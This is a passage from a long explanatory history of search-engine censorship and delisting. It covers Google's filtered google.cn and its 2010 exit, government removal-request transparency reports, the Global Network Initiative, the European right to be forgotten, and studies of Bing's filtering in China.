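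Counting results detects only heavy filtering, so finding it for just 66 of 44,000 terms is weak evidence for Google's claim that filtering touched few searches. When Zhu and colleagues searched google.cn for "hello", they found the notice on the tenth page of results, where Google had removed a single item. Filtering was common when measured by whether the notice appeared on any page, but most users would never have seen the notice.

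Zhu and colleagues also searched for "Falun Gong" on 20 March 2010. All of the first 20 pages were hostile to the movement, and the first 100 came from fewer than 20 domains, all apparently under direct government control. They inferred that, for the most sensitive terms, Google had stopped removing banned sites from its ordinary results and was instead choosing from a short list of approved sites. If so, the notice that "a portion" of the results was missing understated the filtering.

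### The exit, January to July 2010

Google's relations with the Chinese government had worsened well before it left. In June 2009 the government accused google.cn of linking to pornography, demanded that it clean up its results, and disabled some of its search functions. In December, hackers attacked Google and a number of other American companies. Google believed that a main aim was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists (Lee, Liu and Li, 2013, *Searching for Internet Freedom in China*). Google had kept Gmail's servers out of China so that the police could not demand the data, but this did not protect the data from theft.

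On 12 January 2010 Google announced that it would stop filtering google.cn and might have to leave China. Hillary Clinton, the US Secretary of State, said that those who carry out cyberattacks should face consequences. The Chinese government replied that its internet was open and called the American accusations baseless. Other companies were reluctant to follow Google. Bill Gates of Microsoft described China's efforts to censor the internet as "very limited", and Alibaba, which ran Yahoo's Chinese business, called Yahoo's statement in support of Google "reckless".

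After more than two months of negotiation, Google closed its search service at google.cn on 22 March and began redirecting visitors to its Hong Kong site, which offered unfiltered results in the simplified characters used on the mainland. Hong Kong is part of China but was outside both the firewall and the mainland's filtering rules. According to the record of a U.S. Congress commission hearing that week, Google also promised to publicise any government attempt to censor the Hong Kong site.

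Chinese officials objected to the automatic redirect, and Google's operating licence was due for renewal. At the end of June, Google replaced the redirect with a page at google.cn where users had to click a link to reach the Hong Kong site. The government renewed the licence in July.

The government gave no reason for this. Rebecca MacKinnon, a researcher on the Chinese internet whom Lee and colleagues cite, thought China was worried about looking like a place where politics decided who could do business, and that it still needed investment from foreign technology companies. Google also had reasons to compromise. It had withdrawn its filtered search engine but kept its music, translation and map services in China, along with advertising sales and work on its Android phone software.

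### What leaving changed

The exit did end Google's part in the filtering. Zhu and colleagues repeated their comparison 25 times between May 2010 and February 2011, this time using the Hong Kong site, and the terms with unusually few results no longer had anything political in common. Google still applied its strictest pornography filter there and told users so.

For people on the mainland, though, the Hong Kong site was a foreign website behind the firewall, which put them in roughly the same position as before 2006. The state could slow the site down, cut the connection after a forbidden search or block the pages that Google listed, and Lee and colleagues report that it did interfere with the results from time to time. Google's notice disappeared along with google.cn, and a user might instead get an error message that looked like a technical fault.

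Unfiltered Google could show users in China more about what was censored than google.cn did. Its results could include the name and address of the website of the group Human Rights in China even though the link led nowhere, while google.cn could remove the site and leave only a general notice. Thompson reports that before 2006 officials had disliked this feature of unfiltered Google because it constantly reminded people which subjects their leaders feared. Users who got through to the Hong Kong site could therefore see which sites google.cn had removed without naming them.

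However, Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from roughly 30% in 2009 to 26% in 2010, while Baidu's rose from 69% to 73%, according to figures that Zhu and colleagues cite. Supporters of engagement can read this as harm caused by Google's withdrawal. If google.cn showed more than Baidu, as the 2006 tests suggest, then people who switched to Baidu lost access to information.

Defenders of the exit can answer that Baidu had won long before. It had overtaken Google by 2005, and four years of google.cn did not reverse that. Official figures reproduced by The Googlization of Everything (2009), a blog about Google, put Baidu at 76.9% of search users in 2008 and Google at 16.6%. Google had gained slightly since 2007, when it had 14.3%, but so had Baidu. (The official series counts users and gives Google a much lower share than the other figures do, so the two cannot be joined into one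 trend.)

The second reading of why Baidu dominated fits the numbers better, but it doesn't show that leaving was harmless. A fall of four percentage points in a year is substantial for a company with 30% of the market, and figures for 2010 come too early to capture the full effect. Market share also can't settle whether Google should have been filtering in the first place. Brin had wavered on that within months of the launch, telling reporters in June 2006 that "perhaps now the principled approach makes more sense". The question remained open inside Google even after the exit, and the company later worked on a plan to return with another filtered search engine.

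Schrage had also argued that if Google stayed, its competition would push Chinese companies to serve their users better. Removal notices offer a small test of this. Baidu showed none in the 2006 tests, but by 2010 it was placing one at the top of the first page when it had removed results. Google's example may have contributed, though no evidence shows why Baidu changed. Baidu's notices were as vague as Google's had been, but they let outsiders see changes in its filtering. A Baidu search for Wen Jiabao, China's prime minister, brought up no notice in June 2010, but from July onwards Zhu and colleagues saw one every time they checked.

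## 2010 onward: public counts of removals and what notices do to users

In April 2010, a month after closing google.cn, Google began publishing how many government requests it received to remove material. Its chief legal officer, David Drummond, presented the figures as an extension of the notices Google already showed when it removed search results. ITPro's *Google reveals UK's censorship and snooping demands* reported that the figures took this transparency "a step further".

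Google's first figures covered July to December 2009. According to Jinfo's *Government censorship list?*, Brazil made the most removal requests, followed by Germany, India and the United States. Google gave no figure for China, whose demands had caused it the most trouble, because Chinese officials considered the information a state secret.

### How Google counts

In Google's *Government requests to remove content*, a request is one demand from a court or public body, and an item is one thing the request names, such as a web address, a video or an account. For example, three French court orders required Google to delist a total of 115 addresses because the sites infringed broadcasting rights to sports matches. Google delisted 78 of them in France and had already delisted the other 37. A count of this episode could therefore be three requests, 115 items or 78 new removals.

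The plaintiffs in France were defending their own commercial rights. Google counts court orders from such cases as government requests, even when an order is addressed to someone else and a private party forwards it. Its count includes 15 copyright orders, naming 104 addresses, that an Australian law firm sent.

Google's staff assign a reason to each request based on what the requester alleges, which may not be the real motive. Surfshark (2025), a company that sells privacy software, points out that a request can have only one reason. Google warns that governments use defamation, privacy and even copyright law against political speech, so its "government criticism" category must miss some attempts to suppress criticism.

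Google also records whether it removed each item under the law, removed it under its own policies, found it already gone, could not find it, lacked the information to decide, or took no action for some other reason. Until 2019 Google calculated its removal percentages from requests, and since then it has used items, so the earlier and later percentages aren't directly comparable. *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google*, by Maynard, a primary author of the Greater China part of Google's report for ten years, uses a third measure, a removal rate that includes items that were already gone.

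### What the figures show

In the latest period, January to June 2026, Russia made the most requests, followed by South Korea and India. Prokerala's *Content removal requests from Indian agencies, courts to Google jump 61 pc* (2026) reports that India sent 4,006 requests naming 65,091 items. Police sent 72% of the requests and courts 17%. Defamation was the most common ground, with 2,130 requests.

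Google removed 19,883 of the Indian items under local law and 1,415 under its own policies, together 33% of the total. It took no action on 19,402 and said it had too little information about 17,473. The remaining 6,918 were presumably already gone or impossible to find. If all of them were already gone, Maynard's method would give a removal rate of 43%. *What is a content removal request?* explains that Google generally leaves it to courts to decide whether a statement is defamatory. Most of the Indian requests came from the police, which may be one reason the rate isn't higher.

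The grounds cited worldwide have been quite different. Of the 40,239 requests that Google received in the first half of 2024, 30% cited national security, 22% copyright, 14% privacy and security, and only 5% defamation. Compared with the previous six months, the number of requests had fallen by 8% while the number of items had risen by 18%, so a journalist could have reported either a decline or an increase in censorship.

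Requests have grown enormously since the first half of 2011, when there were 950. But web search accounts for only 30% of all requests since 2011, while YouTube accounts for 53%.

Google reports copyright complaints from private parties separately. Its copyright page shows 17.9 billion reported addresses, compared with about 5.6 million items named by governments and courts between 2011 and mid-2024. In *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, Van der Sar found in December 2026 that the page had not changed since early May, although the underlying data had grown by another 3.4 billion addresses. Most of the addresses reported by November's largest sender of complaints were not in Google's index, so Google had nothing to remove from its results.

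### Microsoft's figures for Bing

Microsoft published its first removal figures in 2015. Of the 186 government requests it received in the first half of that year, 165 came from China, according to eWeek's *New Microsoft Transparency Hub Includes Content-Removal Info*.

Microsoft's *Government Requests for Content Removal Report* for July to December 2025 lists 3,170 requests, and Microsoft acted on 93% of them. South Korea sent 2,249, and Microsoft acted on nearly all. It also acted on 351 of China's 384 requests, but on only two of Taiwan's 65 and none of Russia's 14. A year earlier, Microsoft had reported 1,819 requests. The increase came from South Korea, where authorities sent many more requests about intimate images published without consent. Requests from all other countries combined fell by 27%.

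These figures are harder to interpret than Google's, and comparing the two companies' totals is close to meaningless. Microsoft combines the figures for Bing with those for its other consumer services, such as OneDrive and MSN, and does not report the number of items or the grounds. It also leaves out court orders obtained by private parties, so it would not have counted the Australian law firm's 15 orders.

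European law requires a further report from very large search engines. Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for the first half of 2026 lists only 31 government orders, 20 of them from Belgium. This count covers material provided by Bing's users, and the law does not treat the owners of websites Bing indexes as users. The count therefore leaves out ordinary delisting, which most readers would expect a search engine's removal report to cover. In August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the same legal category as Bing (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*).

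### The Global Network Initiative

Outsiders can see from these counts how often a company complied, but the counts don't set a standard for when it should. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had tried to agree on a standard in 2008, when they founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) with human rights groups, investors and academics. They were responding to public criticism, according to a commentary on FindLaw.

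In *The GNI Principles*, member companies promise to obey applicable law but to minimise the harm when a law falls short of international human rights standards. Under the accompanying *Implementation Guidelines*, a company should interpret a demand in the way that restricts expression least and take a narrow view of how far the government's jurisdiction extends. It should ask for the demand in writing, with the legal basis and the name and signature of the responsible official. If the demand seems too broad or unlawful, the company should ask for changes or, in suitable cases, go to court.

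Companies also promise to tell users when they remove something because of a government restriction, to give the reason, and to name the authority behind it. Google.cn's notice, still in use when the Global Network Initiative began, named no authority.

Independent assessors examine each company every two years. GNI's board then decides whether the company is making "good faith efforts" to apply the principles and improving over time. The first assessments covered the three founding companies. GNI reported progress in their policies and procedures for handling government requests, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global Network Initiative Finds Progress by Technology Companies in Meeting Commitments*.

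eWeek's *The Global Network Initiative Balances Freedoms and Business Needs* asked early on whether the commitments were just public relations. They are more than that, since a company that demands a signature from an official makes informal censorship a little harder. But a test of good faith and sound procedure is a lenient one. A company can pass it while removing nearly everything a government asks for, because the principles also tell it to obey the law.

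Secrecy is a more serious problem for the assessments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation resigned from GNI in 2013 after revelations about American surveillance, saying that the government had prevented companies from sharing crucial information with the other members. GNI also concedes in *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* that its work may not change what governments demand, "especially in difficult jurisdictions".

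### What the counts miss

Google considers government requests only in writing and asks officials who make oral requests to submit them in writing. This is a sensible safeguard, but the figures may omit meetings or telephone calls after which a company decides to act on its own. Chinese officials used both. The blacklist that Google's engineers built for google.cn would not have appeared in a count of requests either. A company that filters most thoroughly can receive the fewest requests because it has learned to act before anybody asks.

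Some demands come with a legal ban on discussing them. Google has a category for suppression orders, which are court orders that forbid any discussion of the order and may forbid the company to reveal that it exists. If Google obeys an order whose existence must stay secret, it presumably cannot publish anything that would reveal it. Notices to users can be restricted too. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, usually tells users which authority had something restricted, but not in India, Brazil, Hong Kong and four other places, mainly for legal reasons.

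A third gap occurs when a state complains and the company removes the material under its own rules. In one request that Google describes, the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency asked it to remove a Blogger post and supplied a court order finding that claims on the blog broke a Queensland law on health practitioners. Google removed the post, but for violating Blogger's content policy.

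Google counts this case as one request and one item and records it as a policy removal, so a count of what Google removed because of the law would leave it out. Meta's report counts restrictions based on local law, so a similar case there would probably not appear at all. The Google case could also have been missing from Google's government figures if someone at the agency had reported the post as an ordinary user, since Google excludes everyday complaints from the public.

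Google's choice of rule also affects who loses access. Policy removals usually apply worldwide, so a complaint based on Queensland law may have hidden the post from readers everywhere. Researchers comparing national versions of a service, as Zittrain and Edelman did in 2002, would then find no difference. This doesn't show that Google acted improperly, since the post may well have broken the policy, but nobody outside the company can tell whether Google would have removed it without the agency's request.

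How much this matters varies between companies. Policy removals made up about 7% of what Google took down at India's request in early 2026. Automattic, which owns the blogging service Tumblr, received 171 government demands in the first half of 2025. It removed material for breaking its own policies in 85% of cases, and solely because of the demand in 4%. Governments therefore usually got the material removed, but a reader who counted only the removals made solely because of a demand would conclude that they rarely did.

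### Whether users react

After Google moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong in March 2010, mainland users who searched for Tiananmen Square got a blocked page. The blogger Zhao Jing, who writes as Michael Anti and had ranked the American companies for Thompson in 2006, saw an advantage in this. He predicted that people who had been using google.cn would now notice the censorship. "The most effective censorship should be the censorship you don't know," he told BBC radio, according to Out-Law.

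Google.cn had already been telling users that results were missing, so Anti was predicting that a failed page would make more of an impression than a line of text. He may have been right, although some users would have taken the failure for a technical fault. Whether people notice censorship also matters less than whether they then look for what they cannot see.

In late September 2014, during the pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found that many Instagram users turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which get around the firewall by routing a connection through another country. Within about two days, one VPN app rose from below 1,000th place in China's iPhone download rankings into the top ten. Hobbs and Roberts concluded that the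 block led millions of people to obtain a VPN.

Most of these people wanted their photographs back. But a VPN opens every blocked site. Many of the new users, who had shown little interest in politics before, joined Twitter and Facebook, read blocked Wikipedia pages about politics and followed Chinese activists. The government had therefore increased some people's access to the material it most wanted to hide.

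The block was more likely than the protests to be the main cause of the rise, because it came quickly and Instagram users in particular reacted. But the protests could have made people want a VPN even if Instagram had kept working. It is less clear how much of the later political reading came from having a VPN and how much from events in Hong Kong.

Chen and Yang (2019) could separate causes better in *The Impact of Media Censorship* because they ran an experiment. They recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a randomly chosen group free access to the uncensored internet for up to 18 months. Nearly half of the students offered access never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites.

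For four months, some students also received newsletters about what they could find on those sites and quizzes with prizes about the news there. They began reading foreign news and continued after the newsletters and quizzes ended, so their low interest at the start was not a settled preference. Many had apparently not known that the news was worth their time. They also came to know more about censored events, to trust the Chinese government less and to be more pessimistic about the economy.

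The results of the two studies probably differ because of what people already wanted. In one, millions of people went to some trouble to get around the firewall after losing Instagram, which they had opened every day. In the other, students ignored a free way through the firewall to newspapers they had never read.

Neither study tested a notice. Someone who reads that some results are missing hasn't lost a service they depend on or gained a tool for reaching the missing pages. They are closer to Chen and Yang's students than to Instagram's users, which is a reason to expect most people to read the notice and carry on. A notice might do more if it said what was missing. The newsletters did this to some extent, and Google's link to the Scientology complaint did it completely. But the students also had prizes and months of reminders, so we can't tell from the experiment what a single sentence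 would achieve, even an informative one.

Seltzer's count of clicks on Google's notices shows only that some users were curious. A direct test would randomly assign users to see the same filtered results with no notice, with google.cn's vague notice, or with a notice giving the number of missing pages and the authority responsible. Researchers could then record who repeated the search elsewhere, and whether the effect faded after a hundred notices. Google was well placed to run such a test.

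Notices can be useful to the few people who study censorship, as Baidu's were to Zhu and colleagues, even if nearly all users ignore them.

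## 2014 to 2022: delisting people in Europe and the limits of national borders

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two announcements about properties that the authorities were selling to recover social security debts. One of the debtors was a lawyer, Mario Costeja González. The newspaper later put its old pages online, and in 2009 a Google search for Costeja's name still led to the announcements, although he had settled the matter years earlier. His effort to remove them created what people now call the right to be forgotten. It also brought search companies a new kind of request, from private people who wanted to hide pages that were often accurate and legal.

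### The Google Spain judgment

Costeja first asked the newspaper to take the announcements down. It refused because it had published them lawfully, according to *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*, a summary in the Estonian human rights guide Inimõiguste giid. In 2010 he complained to Spain's data protection authority, which took no action against the newspaper but ordered Google to remove the links. Google challenged the order, and a Spanish court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret European law.

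The CJEU's *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014) rejected Google's argument that it only pointed to what others had published. The judges reasoned that a search engine collects, stores and ranks personal data itself, so the company that runs it is responsible for how it handles that data. A search for someone's name also gathers scattered pages into a profile of that person, which no single newspaper page does. People can therefore ask Google to remove a link without first approaching the publisher, even if the publisher may lawfully keep the page online.

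Information qualifies for removal if it is "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive" given the time that has passed. It need not be false, and the person it concerns need not show that it has caused harm. That person's privacy generally outweighs the public's interest in finding the page, except when the person has a role in public life (Margoni, 2014, *Court of Justice of the European Union*).

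The company applies this test first. If it refuses, the person can take the case to a data protection authority or a court. The procedure is one-sided because nobody represents the readers whose interest the company is supposed to weigh. Regulators will object if a company refuses too often, but there may be no one to complain when it removes too much.

### How Google decides

Google opened an online form for delisting requests on 29 May 2014 and received 27,441 within days. Requesters list the exact address of each page, explain how it concerns them and why Google should remove it, and give the name (or nickname) for which they want it delisted.

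*Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) reports that at least one reviewer at Google reads each delisting request and that no part of the decision is automated. The reviewer checks that the request is valid and has a connection to Europe, then considers who the requester is, what the page contains and who published it.

Google's *Right to be forgotten overview* explains how Google applies these considerations. An architect is more likely to get a page about their family life delisted than a page criticising their work. Google will almost never delist information about a head of government. It defers strongly to government websites because it reasons that officials have chosen to keep the information public, and it gives some weight to journalists' judgment. It is much more willing to delist information about health, religion or sexual orientation.

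For a criminal conviction, Google considers whether readers still need the information to protect themselves and when local law treats the conviction as spent. The imaginary former mayor convicted of bribery would have a difficult case, because the crime concerned public office and a newspaper reported it. But a mayor who had left politics for good, and whose conviction was spent, might have a better chance than one planning to stand again.

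Google publishes anonymous examples of its decisions. It removed 12 pages about an Austrian who had faced legal proceedings over banned nationalist lyrics on a party invitation, because the person had been a student at the time and was not politically active. It refused to remove 11 pages about alleged professional misconduct by a Bulgarian politician. Some also mentioned the politician's sexual orientation, but the politician had already written about that in a book.

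If Google grants a request, the page disappears only from searches for the person's name. In Costeja's case, someone searching for old property auctions could still find the announcements. This is much less drastic than deleting the page from the index, though for most private people a search for their name is the one that matters.

### What people ask Google to hide

By mid-February 2025, when the published data end, Google had received 1,728,375 requests naming 6,809,234 addresses, according to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. It had delisted 3,028,798 of the addresses, or 51.3% of those it had decided on. The percentage leaves out about 900,000 addresses, which were presumably awaiting review or more information from the requester.

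Bertram and colleagues had found that Google delisted a lower share, 44.5%, of the 3.2 million addresses it ruled on in the first five years. If the two counts are comparable, Google has delisted roughly 60% of the addresses it has ruled on since mid-2019. It isn't clear from the totals whether its reviewers have become more generous or people have sent stronger requests. The number of requests also grew, from about 124,000 in 2018 to 177,000 in 2024.

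In the first five years, the delisting rate ranged from 3% to 100% depending on the type of information, with politicians' platforms near the bottom and medical details near the top. Across countries, it ranged from 25% to 53%. People in France and Germany often asked to delist social media and directory pages, while those in Italy and the United Kingdom were three times as likely to ask to delist pages from news sites.

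News and government sites together accounted for only 21% of the addresses people asked Google to delist, although Costeja's case and most of the public argument concerned old news. Social media and directories made up 29%. Google has delisted more pages from mrkoll.se, a Swedish directory of people, than from any other site. Private individuals have sent about 91% of requests since 2016, and politicians and officials less than 2%.

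In the first five years, 1,000 requesters, many of them law firms and reputation management companies, submitted 16% of the addresses named in delisting requests. The procedure costs nothing, but someone who can pay a professional to find every unwelcome page and argue for its removal probably benefits more from it.

Bertram and colleagues all worked for Google, and they could not publish the web addresses or the reasons for individual decisions without exposing the people concerned. They acknowledge that this makes their research hard to reproduce. Outsiders found forged court orders in the Lumen archive because they could read the documents. For privacy requests, outsiders have only totals and examples chosen by Google, so they cannot tell whether its reviewers decide well.

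### A notice for nearly every name

Google usually told searchers when it had removed something. In a search for a person's name, such as Costeja's, a notice would have defeated the purpose of the removal by suggesting that the person had something to hide. Google considered marking the removals anyway. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Show A Right To Be Forgotten Removal Notice Without Removal Requests* quotes a report that European regulators objected to the notices for that reason.

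Google instead put a general notice below the results of most searches that looked like a person's name, whether or not it had removed anything: "Some results may have been removed under data protection law in Europe." Search Engine Land's *Why Everyone In The EU May Look Like They’ve Made A “Right To Be Forgotten” Request In Google* pointed out that Google had abandoned the original aim of telling users when a particular set of results was incomplete.

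That criticism is correct, and the notice Yahoo China put on every page in 2006 had the same defect. But while the vagueness helped the Chinese government conceal what it was censoring, in Europe it protected a private person who had a legal right not to be singled out. Readers could at least learn from the European notice that the results for a name might be incomplete, and those who needed to know more could look elsewhere.

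### What publishers learned

Google also told website owners which of their pages it had delisted. It did not name the person who had asked, but readers can sometimes work out who it was from the article. In autumn 2014 Google told the *New York Times* that it was removing links to five of the newspaper's articles. The newspaper reported the removals and identified two people. Fortune (2014) described this response as measured, since a more hostile publisher could have named everybody.

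Several British news organisations published lists of their delisted articles. Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016), in *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media*, collected 283 of the articles, 167 of them from the BBC. Many concerned serious matters, such as sexual assault, murder and financial misconduct. Xue and colleagues thought Google had probably delisted many of these because the convictions were spent or courts had rejected the accusations, but they did not check individual cases.

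Xue and colleagues then worked out who had made the requests. They used software to extract the names in each article, and most articles contained only one or two. Google hides a page only from searches for the requester's name. So if an article appears in a search on its subject but not in a search for a person named in it, that person probably made the request. This method identified 80 requesters, who accounted for 103 of the articles.

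The same comparison works without a publisher's list. Xue and colleagues used it to find two delisted articles that nobody had publicised and to identify the people behind the requests. They wanted only to show that the method was possible. A similar comparison of Google's national versions exposed its French and German filtering in 2002. The more precisely a company limits a removal, the easier it is to discover by comparing searches, and the difficulty is that people looking for gossip can use this test as well as auditors.

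### The Swedish fine

In March 2020, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (2020) fined Google 75 million kronor, about €7 million, partly for failing to remove two results properly and partly for sending messages telling publishers about removals. The authority argued that a site owner who learned of a removal could move the page to a new address, where Google would list it again. It also thought that Google's warning about these messages on the request form could discourage people from applying.

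Google replied that publishers needed the messages to challenge mistaken or fraudulent removals. A Stockholm court rejected this argument in November 2020. According to Edvardsen's *Swedish court rejects Google's appeal in RTBF case*, the judges found it hard to understand because Google sent the messages only after removing a result. They upheld the 50 million kronor fine for the messages but cut the rest of the penalty from 25 million to 2 million.

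The court's point about timing is weak. A message that arrives after a removal cannot prevent a mistake, but it can lead to a correction, as the *Wall Street Journal*'s findings on false copyright complaints did in 2020. The court argued more convincingly that once Google has decided in someone's favour, it should not then undermine that decision.

An appeal court set the total fine at 50 million kronor in November 2021. It became final in December 2022, when Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court refused to hear a further appeal (Digital Policy Alert, *IMY investigation of Google LLC concerning data processing*).

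The order, which the authority (then called Datainspektionen) published in Swedish, concerned requests about searches that people could make from Sweden. It also let Google inform a publisher if the person requesting delisting wanted it to. Google nevertheless stopped telling publishers in any country which pages it had delisted, and it told the *Guardian* that the Swedish decision confirmed guidance for the whole EU. A ruling about Sweden therefore reduced what publishers in other countries could learn, so its effects leaked across borders through Google's notices rather than its search results.

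### From national versions to the user's location

At first Google delisted pages only from its European versions, such as google.es and google.fr. Anyone in Europe could still find them by going to google.com, as people in France and Germany had done in 2002. European regulators thought this made delisting far too easy to get around.

In 2015 the French data protection authority, known as CNIL, told Google to apply delistings to every version of its search engine. Google refused, but in early 2016 it offered to use signals such as the IP address to hide a delisted page from people in the requester's country on all versions, including google.com. Experts had proposed the same kind of location filter for Yahoo's auctions in 2000. CNIL found the offer inadequate and fined Google €100,000 in March 2016.

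The dispute was about whose law should decide what people in other countries can read. CNIL argued that a right to privacy means little if it depends on where the searcher is. An employer in New York can reject a job applicant because of an old article just as easily as one in Paris, and a searcher in Paris can use a VPN to appear to be in New York.

But the United States protects the publication of true information much more strongly than Europe does, and Americans never agreed to the European balance. Other countries could also demand worldwide removals if France could. Russia passed its own delisting law in 2015, which also covers information that breaks Russian law. If each country could order removals worldwide, users everywhere would see only what the strictest governments allowed.

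The French Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, referred the case to the CJEU. In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés* (2019), decided in September, the CJEU held that EU law did not require Google to delist a page worldwide. Google did have to delist it from the versions of its search engine for all member states, and to take measures that would at least discourage people in the EU from reaching it through other versions.

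### One name in three cities

Suppose a newspaper in Madrid reported in 2008 that a local bookkeeper was about to stand trial for fraud. The court acquitted her, but the report is still the top result for her name. She asks Google to delist it, and Google agrees. Under Google's currently published rules, whether a search for her name returns the report depends on the searcher's location and the version of Google they use.

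| Searcher's location | Google's Spanish or French version | Google's American version |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid | Missing | Missing |
| Paris | Missing | Listed |
| New York | Missing | Listed |

In Madrid the report is missing from both versions because the searcher is in the bookkeeper's own country. In Paris it is missing from the French version, which a searcher there would normally use, but switching to the American version brings it back. In New York an ordinary search finds it, and the removal affects only searchers who choose a European version.

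The result for Paris is surprising, because the CJEU wanted Google to discourage people anywhere in the EU from switching versions in this way. Google could argue that giving Parisians the French version by default is discouragement enough, since most people never change versions. That is a weak reading of the ruling, particularly since Google could already hide the report from people in Paris on every version, as it does for people in Madrid.

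In all three cities, a search for the bookkeeper's former employer and the word "fraud" may still find the report. A prospective employer in Madrid who knows only her name would miss it, but a journalist who already knows about the trial would find it.

### Orders that reach further

The 2019 ruling left national authorities free to order worldwide delisting after weighing the person's privacy against freedom of information. *Google LLC v. Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)*, a case note published by Cambridge, describes this as leaving the door "wide open". That overstates how easily an authority could use the power, since it would have to justify each order. Still, Google did not win a general rule that one country's removals must stop at its border.

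Sweden had already tried a narrower approach. In its decision on Google's practices, Datainspektionen (2017) wanted some removals to cover searches from other countries when the results had a special connection to Sweden and to the person concerned. For example, few readers elsewhere might miss a Swedish-language page about a private person in Sweden. This test harms foreign readers less than removing results worldwide for every request, but it still lets officials in one country decide what people in another can find.

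The Supreme Court of Canada approved a worldwide order in *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.* (2017), a case about business rather than privacy. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of selling Equustek's products as its own and misusing Equustek's trade secrets. Datalink left the province and kept selling online in defiance of court orders. Google removed several hundred of Datalink's pages from google.ca, but Datalink could put its goods on new pages, and customers abroad could still find it through other versions of Google.

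A court in British Columbia therefore ordered Google to delist Datalink's websites everywhere, and the Supreme Court upheld the order seven to two. The majority reasoned that a removal limited to Canada would not stop the harm. It did not think that hiding the sites of a company selling goods unlawfully seriously threatened free expression. It told Google to return to the Canadian courts if the order required it to break another country's law.

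Google went to a federal court in California instead. In November 2017 Judge Edward Davila temporarily blocked enforcement of the order in the United States, and made the block permanent in December. He relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an American law that protects online services from liability for what other people publish. Google then asked the court in British Columbia to lift its order. The court refused in 2018 because Davila had found that American law allowed Google to list the sites, but had not found that it forbade Google to remove them.

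Each court's reasoning made sense under its own law, and neither could overrule the other. Equustek had a stronger case for a worldwide order than most people who use the right to be forgotten, since selling another firm's products under a false name is illegal in many countries. An American court would not enforce even that order, so American courts seem unlikely to enforce a French order to hide an accurate newspaper article.

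### Who has to prove that a page is wrong

In many delisting cases, the person admits that the page is accurate but argues that it no longer matters. In December 2022, the CJEU considered a complaint about accuracy (case C-460/20). Two managers of investment companies wanted Google to delist articles that criticised their business and to remove thumbnail photos of them from its search results. They said the articles contained false claims. Google refused because it could not tell whether the claims were true, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the CJEU who had to establish the facts.

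The CJEU ruled that a person who asks a search engine to delist a result must prove that the information is "manifestly inaccurate", as NBC News' *Google must remove ‘manifestly inaccurate’ data, top E.U. court says* reports. The inaccuracy must affect a significant part of the content. The person has to supply only the evidence they could reasonably be expected to find, and does not need to win a case against the publisher first.

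Google does not have to investigate. It must remove the link if the evidence makes the error obvious, and otherwise may keep the link until a court decides.

This is a sensible division of work for a company that, as it admits, cannot call witnesses or take sworn evidence. It works for people who have documents to prove their innocence. If an article claimed that the court had convicted the bookkeeper in Madrid, she could send Google her acquittal. Someone falsely accused by an anonymous blogger of cruelty to a former partner may have no document that disproves it, and would probably need to go to court. The test also assumes that someone other than the search company wrote the false statement, which isn't true when an AI assistant writes it.

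The ruling came too late to make much difference to the two managers. Google said that the articles had long been offline and that its search no longer showed the links or photographs. But the judges also ruled that when Google learns of pending legal proceedings over the accuracy of a page, it must add a warning about them to the search result. Unlike the general notice below a search for a name, this warning leaves the page in the results and identifies it as disputed.

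## 2010 to 2023: search engines that stayed under filtering rules

After Google closed google.cn in 2010, Microsoft kept a filtered version of Bing running in mainland China, where it became the last major foreign search engine. Microsoft's head of communications, Frank Shaw, later defended this decision, saying that leaving would "only serve to cut people off from information they otherwise have through Bing", according to Neowin's *New report claims to have info on Microsoft's censorship of Bing*.

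Google had made much the same argument for opening google.cn. The argument depends on the foreign company showing people more than its Chinese competitors do. Researchers checked whether Bing did so in 2014 and again in 2023. They also found signs of Chinese filtering in what Bing showed people in North America.

### Pages that Baidu listed and Bing did not

In 2014 a researcher using the pseudonym Xia Chu ran more than 30,000 search terms through Bing from inside and outside China. GreatFire, a group that campaigns against Chinese internet censorship, checked the results and published them in *Bing Bests Baidu Censorship*. Xia found 139 terms for which Bing showed users in China no results, 329 websites that it never listed there, and 1,593 individual pages that it left out.

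Some of the missing pages were on Chinese websites. He Weifang, a law professor at Peking University known for supporting democracy, had a blog hosted by the Chinese company NetEase. Baidu listed the blog, but Bing hid all of it, showing an empty page below a notice that some results were missing.

Bing also hid an encyclopedia page about a children's cartoon, *Pleasant Goat and Big Big Wolf*. One character is a small white dog who runs people over with the tank wheels she has for legs. Xia suspected that the words "tank" and "run over" had triggered a filter meant for the Tiananmen Square massacre. According to Quartz's *Here's why Bing China censors this cute tank-dog*, Xia also thought that pages usually stayed on Bing's blacklist even after the offending words were gone.

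These cases are good evidence of overblocking because NetEase and Baidu answered to the same government as Microsoft and had not removed the pages. Officials may have been stricter with a foreign company, but it is hard to believe they asked Microsoft to hide the cartoon dog or the *New York Times* sports page, which was also missing.

Microsoft replied that its policy was to remove results "as narrowly as possible" and promised to correct mistakes. It restored five of the 329 websites: the Japanese, French, German, Dutch and Swedish editions of Wikipedia. The other 324 were still missing when GreatFire published its findings. But Xia's lists covered only Bing, so they could not show whether Baidu was hiding pages that Bing listed.

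### More rules on Baidu, broader rules on Bing

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, made a more even comparison in *Missing Links* (2023). It tested three web search engines (Baidu, Sogou and Bing), the shopping site Jingdong, and four services for posting videos, short messages or questions (Weibo, Douyin, Bilibili and Baidu Zhidao).

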